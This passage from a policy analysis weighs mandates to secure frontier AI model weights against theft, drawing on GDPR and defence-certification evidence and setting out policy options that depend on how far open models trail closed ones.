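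### Evidence from privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and applies to companies of every size. Economists have studied its effect on competition much more closely than the effect of security rules.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside suppliers of advertising, analytics and other services appeared on more than 27,000 leading websites. A week after GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained relative to other suppliers. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

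Janssen, Kesler and colleagues found a larger effect on new products in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the loss of about a third of the available apps to GDPR and found that the number of new apps fell by half.

In a 2018 working paper, Jia, Jin and Wagman found that investment in young EU technology companies also fell after GDPR. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly funding deals fell by about 18% and the average amount per deal by about 40%. The study covered only a few months after the law took effect, so some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply it.

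Together, these studies are good evidence that a costly rule can hurt small and new companies more than large ones. But GDPR covers millions of organisations, while a weight-security mandate might cover a dozen. The websites could also share the blame if a supplier broke the law, which gave them another reason to drop small suppliers.

That second mechanism could operate in AI even if the mandate exempted small developers. A bank that buys access to a model might require the security certificate that large developers have to hold. A small developer would then have to pay for certification to win the bank's business.

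### Evidence from security certification

CMMC shows how much of the burden can come from proving compliance. The Pentagon estimated that an independent Level 2 assessment, with the yearly confirmations that follow, would cost a small contractor about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. The yearly cost would be 1.75% of revenue for a contractor that brings in $2 million a year and about 0.004% for one that brings in $1 billion. The Pentagon left out the cost of the Level 2 security measures themselves, because contractors already had to have them.

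Many contractors didn't have them, though. Mitch and colleagues describe a 2019 audit of contractors who had vouched for their own compliance, which found that some lacked multifactor authentication and others handled sensitive information poorly. Letting small companies certify themselves is cheap, but in this case it hid the failures the rules should have prevented.

It is too early to say how many small contractors CMMC certification will drive away. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the number of small businesses winning defence contracts fell by 43% between 2011 and 2020. That was before certification applied, so it can't have caused the fall.

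Cloud companies that sell to federal agencies need a separate authorisation called FedRAMP, whose strictest standard is part of RAND's SL4. In 2024 GAO reported that authorisation cost from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. Mitch and colleagues add that the programme struggled to process applications, and some agencies used unauthorised services while they waited. A large company can rely on its other sales during the delay, but a start-up that depends on one government contract may not survive it. A mandate therefore needs enough inspectors as well as a reasonable standard.

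### Which competitors would a mandate remove?

Critics often add that open developers wouldn't have to pay for security, since a published model has no weights to hide. This is nearly true, because under a rule like the EU's, a developer that plans to publish would have to protect the weights only during training and testing, before release.

But the exemption makes it harder for a mandate to protect the largest companies. The mandate would burden small closed developers but barely affect their open competitors, which already compete on price. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two papers that found open-weight models 70% to 90% cheaper to use than equally capable closed ones. One of them also found that market shares on an online marketplace moved with relative prices and abilities, as they would if open and closed models were substitutes.

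A security mandate could give a leading closed developer some power over customers who need abilities that no open model has, but little over other customers. It would do more to protect the leaders from competition if developers stopped publishing the weights of good models.

Defenders of a mandate also argue that small companies already can't compete at the frontier. The Washington think tank CNAS expects rising training costs to create an oligopoly there, with or without security rules. A company that can't raise billions for chips can't enter that market anyway, so security costs don't keep it out. But this argument is weaker for a developer that has raised just enough to compete, because another $300 million a year in security costs could put it out of business.

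The strongest reason to accept some loss of competition is that most victims of a theft are outside the company. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in wartime. The flaw doesn't hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little reason to pay for the defence. A mandate on all the leading developers would also remove the disadvantage of tightening security alone, so it could make competition among them fairer.

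### Reducing the burden on small developers

The simplest remedy is to exempt smaller developers. A revenue threshold, such as California's $500 million, exempts a company regardless of which models it trains. But a small company could train a dangerous model, and thieves would then target that company. A threshold based on training compute applies to the model instead, so it would cover this case, but the developer might not be able to afford the required security.

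This problem should be rare at first. CNAS estimates that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. Over a six-month capability gap, that cost only halves, so few small companies could train a model as good as the leaders' before an open model caught up.

A sharp threshold also discourages growth. In the $300 million example, a developer whose revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million would owe the whole amount. With a 50% profit margin, it would need another $600 million in sales to make up for it. French companies face a milder version of this problem because many labour rules begin at 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found that unusually many companies stay just below that size.

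Mitch and colleagues avoid part of this by proposing tiers, in which duties increase with the model's training compute. They also note that flexible standards let a company choose the cheapest measure that works, but small health-care providers struggled with the risk assessments such standards require, even with government templates. A small developer may prefer a plain list of rules. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, included talks on an SL3 and an SL5 standard at a July workshop on data-centre security. A common standard would at least save each company from writing its own.

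Subsidies are reasonable when most of the benefit goes to the public, but they can easily favour the largest developers. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper electricity to developers that reach SL4 or SL5. A discount of $10 per megawatt-hour would save a developer with a one-gigawatt site about $88 million a year, and one with a 20-megawatt site less than $2 million. A grant towards the fixed costs of security would do more for competition.

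Shared facilities would divide the fixed cost of security among developers. If ten small developers split a $300 million yearly bill, each would pay $30 million. Nevo proposes government-owned SL5 data centres, run with private partners as the US Department of Energy's national laboratories are. He would start with small pilot sites that run finished models. These sites could also take in a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. A small developer that can't afford its own secure building might be able to afford rent at a shared one. But a shared site would attract every capable spy agency, and someone would have to decide which companies got a place. The pilots also wouldn't protect weights during training.

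Phased deadlines suit measures that companies can add gradually. RAND generally recommends completing one level before spending heavily on the next, and the Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in stages over three years. But if open models catch up in three to eight months, a one-year grace period for each new model would remove nearly all the protection. A single grace period, starting when a company first crosses the threshold, makes more sense.

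### Would cost relief lead developers to publish?

A developer that publishes its weights no longer has to pay to guard them. That gives it a reason to publish, but the saving is small compared with the revenue it might lose. Suppose publishing cut a model's price by 70% to 90%, the difference Björkegren cites, and usage stayed the same. The developer with $65 billion in revenue would lose at least $45 billion to save $300 million. A saving of that size would exceed the lost revenue only for a company with revenue below about $330 million to $430 million.

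The real break-even point could be lower, because other companies would host the model and take some of the sales, or higher, because a lower price would attract more customers. Either way, the incentive to publish mainly affects small closed developers. A revenue threshold of $500 million would exempt them and so remove the incentive. The EU's exemption also removes it for models that open ones have overtaken, since their developers can stop paying for protection without publishing anything.

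The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a different kind of relief to encourage publication. Leading American developers are asking Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation. The institute would grant it to developers that release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of the risks. The models must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the developers' intellectual property. The institute acknowledges that few may qualify.

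Such a deal could help small companies that build on open models, and competition among hosts offering the same model would push its price towards the cost of computing. It could also hurt small closed developers, who would have to compete with free models from the largest companies while those companies worked together on security.

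## Which policy suits a narrow gap, and which a wide one?

A narrow gap between closed and open models favours spending on society's defences and on cheap, basic security. A gap of four to twelve months makes a binding standard at about SL3 worthwhile, and a gap of more than a year can justify SL4 or SL5, partly at public expense. Unreleased models need strong protection whatever the gap.

These boundaries are illustrative because they rest on the earlier cost example, whose inputs are invented. A mandate that prevented more harm would be worthwhile at a shorter gap.

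### What each instrument needs

Governments have at least eight instruments and can combine most of them.

| Instrument | What it needs in order to work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Binding standard | Inspectors, a clear definition of who must comply, and penalties that hurt | It is hard to enforce abroad |
| Liability after a theft | Victims who can trace the harm to the stolen model, and a developer able to pay | Many thefts may stay secret |
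| Subsidy or government-run protection | Public money and a fair way to choose who gets it | It can favour the largest developers |
| Procurement conditions | Developers who want government contracts | Other developers can ignore them |
| Shared threat intelligence | Agencies willing to share secrets, and companies willing to admit break-ins | A warning doesn't pay for repairs |
| Export licensing of weights | Exporters who ask for permission | Thieves don't apply for licences |
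| Spending on society's defences | Time, and staff to repair vulnerable systems | Hospitals and volunteers are short of both |
| Agreements with rivals | A shared interest and a way to check compliance | Spying is hard to detect |

Mitch and colleagues developed four policy models for the United States from instruments like these. In the strictest, Congress would create a regulator that sorts developers by training compute. A developer that used more than 10^26 operations would have to plan for state attackers and let government hackers test its defences. One that used between 10^23 and 10^26 would follow a fixed list of controls, which could roughly match SL3, and one that used less could certify itself.

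The proposed fines look weak for small developers. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more for each day the violation continued. But Mitch and colleagues suggest capping the total at a share of revenue, such as 2%. For a company with $500 million in sales, the cap would be $10 million, a thirtieth of the $300 million a year that security cost in the earlier example. The regulator could also halt the company's training or deployment of frontier models, which is a stronger threat than the fines.

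Another policy model would apply only to developers whose systems federal agencies use. Systems handling personnel data would need SL1 to SL3, those handling law-enforcement data SL4, and those handling secret intelligence SL5. These requirements are meant to stop anyone from tampering with models the government relies on, so their value depends little on the capability gap.

An industry consortium could instead certify its own members and publish the names of those that fail. Mitch and colleagues expect it to set weaker standards, because strict ones would discourage companies from joining. The electricity and card-payment industries run similar schemes, but their enforcement still depends on government-authorised powers. In the lightest model, companies regulate themselves and the government helps with standards, intelligence, test attacks and staff vetting.

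Mitch and colleagues would choose among the four policies mainly by how dangerous AI is and whether the market already gives companies enough reason to protect it. The capability gap affects both. If a free model is nearly as good as a company's own, theft of the company's model adds less danger, and the company has less commercial reason to guard it.

### Would liability work better than a standard?

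A government could make developers pay for the harm that follows a theft instead of telling them how to guard their weights. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay for all the harm, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and how much each approach costs to administer.

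Liability costs less to administer than inspection because courts act only after something has gone wrong, while inspectors have to visit every developer. Developers also know their own systems better than a regulator does, although intelligence agencies know more about state attackers. But developers may be unable to pay for the damage from a disaster, and they could easily escape a lawsuit if nobody learned that their weights had been stolen.

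In the earlier example with a six-month gap, each theft does $10 billion of harm and the mandate prevents 0.15 thefts a year, so the mandate is worth $1.5 billion a year to the public. Suppose victims can trace only one theft in ten to the developer, which can pay them at most $2 billion. The threat of lawsuits then makes the same security worth only 0.15 × 0.1 × $2 billion = $30 million a year to the developer, a fiftieth of its value to the public.

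Liability adjusts to the capability gap without anyone measuring it in advance. Courts generally ask whether the harm would have happened anyway, so a developer could defend itself by showing that the criminals who used its stolen weights could have done the same with a free model. Shavell thought the best policy would often combine liability with regulation. Here, liability could add pressure on developers that meet the letter of a standard but ignore obvious weaknesses.

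### A gap of under three months

With a two-month gap, the formula from the earlier example gives the mandate a benefit of $0.3 billion a year, a third of its cost. A cheaper rule could still be worthwhile. If it cost $0.1 billion a year and prevented half as many thefts, its benefit would be $0.15 billion a year.

Against criminals, the most effective policy is to spend more on society's defences. This helps whether the attacker stole a model, downloaded one or tricked a closed one into helping. If free models let criminals do $5 billion of harm a month (another invented figure), spending $0.9 billion a year on defences would pay for itself by preventing 1.5% of that harm. After Project Glasswing, the obvious use for the money is to pay people to check and fix the software flaws that AI finds, because it already finds far more than maintainers can handle.

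Liability loses most of its effect because a developer can usually point to a free substitute. Export licensing also does little, since anyone refused a licence can download something similar.

A state gains little by copying a released model that it can nearly match for free, but it might still want to tamper with the model or search it for weaknesses. Procurement conditions and shared intelligence therefore keep much of their value. SL4 protection for a few unreleased models does too, because a thief who takes a model before its release, as someone might have done with Mythos, gains extra months of access.

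### A gap of four to twelve months

Most 2026 measurements of the gap in hacking ability fall in this range, although the gap is nearer three months on some general indexes. With an eight-month gap, the mandate in the example is worth $2.1 billion a year, more than twice its cost.

A binding SL3 standard helps most against criminals, but the regulator would have to act quickly. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers 30 days to correct critical failures and 90 days to correct moderate ones, with yearly audits for the middle tier. If the gap is six months, a 90-day repair uses up half of a new model's lead, and an open model might overtake the new model before the first audit. Inspecting a developer's systems before training begins would be better than examining each finished model.

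Giving defenders early access to new models is also especially useful when the gap is this size, because a shorter head start often ends before users have installed the patches. Liability becomes somewhat more useful, but experts for each side could argue for years over what a particular gang could have done with a free model.

The best models need SL4 to protect them against leading states. SL4 costs more, which strengthens the case for a subsidy. Shared intelligence is useful too, because an agency can warn a developer about a particular spying operation long before the developer could rebuild its network. The government could also require SL4 of its suppliers, though Mitch and colleagues warn that strict conditions might deter developers from selling to it.

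### A gap of more than a year

When the gap is wide, criminals and states have no free substitute for a stolen model for many months. This makes SL5 protection easier to justify for the most capable models, including in government-run data centres. Export licensing also becomes somewhat more useful, because each foreign site that holds a copy of the weights is another place to steal them from.

If the gap is wide, victims could more easily prove that an attack needed the stolen model, but the harm could exceed what even a large developer can pay. Society would have more time to improve its defences, though a long quiet period may persuade companies to put off repairs.

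A wider gap also gives rivals more reason to steal. In the table below, attempted thefts rise in proportion to the gap, and the mandate still stops three-quarters of the thefts that would otherwise succeed. The last column shows the yearly harm from the remaining thefts.

| Gap | Yearly benefit if attempts stay constant | Yearly benefit if attempts rise with the gap | Yearly harm the mandate doesn't prevent |
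|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $0.3 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.03 billion |
| 6 months | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 18 months | $5.1 billion | $15.3 billion | $5.1 billion |

If theft attempts rise with the gap, the mandate prevents about ten times as much harm at 18 months as at six, but the harm it fails to prevent is also about ten times as large. A standard strong enough for the shorter gap would probably be too weak for the longer one. A government that widens the gap, for instance by blocking distillation, should therefore expect to need better security. Chip controls are a partial exception, because they can leave a state with too few chips to make full use of the weights it steals.

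### Should the duty end when an open model catches up?

Under a floating threshold, the rule stops applying to a closed model once an open model surpasses it. The EU Code bases this comparison on the models' capabilities, while the abandoned American export rule based it on training compute.

The basic idea is sound, because guarding a model that is worse in every respect than a free one mostly wastes money. The saving would matter most to small developers, since the leaders always have newer models to protect.

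But someone has to decide when an open model has caught up. The American and British government institutes could decide this, though the answer depends on the subject tested and the test used.

A developer can also lose its protection faster than it can rebuild it. Further post-training might put an overtaken model back in the lead, as Z.ai's improvements to GLM-5.2 suggest, but reaching SL3 takes six to twelve months. If the developer had dismissed its security staff after the model was overtaken, thieves could steal the improved model for most of the time it led.

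A developer's legal duty to secure its model would also depend on what its competitors publish. A foreign government that wanted to steal a closed model could encourage a company to release an open model that narrowly beat the closed one on the regulator's tests. The duty would then end, even if the closed model was still better at something the tests had missed.

Legislators could fix much of this by ending the duty to secure a model's weights only when an open model outperforms it in every dangerous field, on private tests and by more than the margin of error. Under that rule, the duty for a leading model from February 2026 would probably have lasted until at least September, rather than perhaps ending soon after June.

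A delay would help with sudden lapses. If the duty continued for three months after an open model caught up, a small developer would pay another $75 million, but the regulator would have time to check the result. The developer might also release an improved model in that time and so avoid having to rebuild its security.

Unreleased models need a permanent minimum level of security, perhaps SL3 for any developer above a certain size. Outsiders can't compare these models with open ones, and some are dangerous because of the systems they can reach. The minimum should apply to the network that holds the models, since researchers make too many variants to assess each one. With these changes, a floating threshold would mainly help small developers whose models have fallen well behind.

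### Rules for open models

A government can also try to control the gap itself by setting conditions on open release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show it is safe. It notes that, without a common standard, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

At least one leading Chinese publisher, Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, accepts part of this argument. It worked with the safety organisation Concordia AI on voluntary guidelines. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say that developers should become cautious at a lower level of dangerous ability if they plan to publish their model's weights. They also consider how well society could cope with misuse.

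A regulator could base decisions on both publication and security on whether society can cope with everyone having a certain ability. If it can, developers can publish models with that ability and needn't guard them heavily against criminals. If not, developers should hold those models back and protect them. Holding a model back achieves little without weight security, because a thief could publish it. A single developer outside the system could also undo the restriction by publishing its own model with the same ability.

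The Manhattan Institute proposes trading antitrust relief for scheduled open releases, which would encourage publication instead. If those models were better than China's, as the institute wants, they would narrow the gap and make stolen weights less valuable. Defenders would also know from the schedule roughly when criminals would get a new ability for free.

The trade suits a narrow gap much better than a wide one. When Chinese developers are two months behind, an American release gives criminals little that they wouldn't soon have anyway, but if the gap is 18 months, the same release could give them more than a year of progress. The independent risk tests in the proposal would therefore have to become stricter as the gap widened.

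### Does a longer lead allow more restraint?

The gap between American and Chinese models also affects how much American developers can slow down. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risks, if developers used the time for safety research. But he would limit any slowdown to the length of the democracies' lead over China.

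Suppose American developers are six months ahead and Chinese developers keep their pace. If the Americans work at half speed, they fall six months behind their original schedule in a year and lose their lead. At three-quarters speed, they keep the lead for two years, but the total delay is still six months.

But Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so they might slow down too. If they slowed by half as much as the Americans did, a six-month lead would allow a 12-month delay. Theft of model weights would shorten the delay a lead allows, so any slowdown that relies on a lead also relies on weight security.

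Qian found nobody in Washington who could say how large a lead would be enough. She thinks people there judge the lead less by test results than by their fears about China's other advantages, many of which she considers exaggerated. One such fear is that Chinese researchers are leaving the United States. In research she cites, 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.

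Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that the United States and its allies might be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that this would be enormously advantageous. It presents this lead as a goal, without committing to slow down after reaching it. The lead is also about as long as the extra time Amodei wants, so if China kept its pace, the slowdown would use up the whole lead.

Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* which abilities the lead should cover, how long it should last, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. One likely reaction is to try harder to steal the weights. A government serious about restraint could commit in advance to a slowdown once independent tests showed, say, a nine-month lead in hacking and AI research. This commitment would require much the same measurements as a floating threshold.

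### Agreements with rivals

The United States could slow down by more than its lead if China agreed to slow down too. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Amodei describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Neither country seems keen on the more ambitious ones. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. The two governments have, however, taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

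It isn't clear whether a wider gap makes agreement easier. Anthropic argues that the United States can negotiate best from a large lead, and that a close race discourages both sides from adopting safety rules. But a country that is far behind may refuse a deal that would preserve its disadvantage. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader sometimes pauses while the follower races to catch up. In that model, the follower stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when it has fewer chips. This result is only theoretical, but it suggests that sharing evidence of danger could matter more to an agreement than lengthening the lead.

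Verification limits what the two countries could agree on. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which other countries couldn't reliably detect from a distance. In AI, anyone can see when a company publishes its weights, but a theft may stay secret for years. A promise not to publish models that could help make biological weapons would therefore be easier to check than a promise not to steal weights.

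The two governments may also share an interest in such a promise, because China's draft export rules already aim to keep dangerous hacking tools from non-state groups. A narrow gap would strengthen that interest, since each country could do about as much damage as the other by publishing. But criminals could still steal an unpublished model from whichever country guarded its models less well, so the agreement would also need to require both to meet a minimum standard of weight security.
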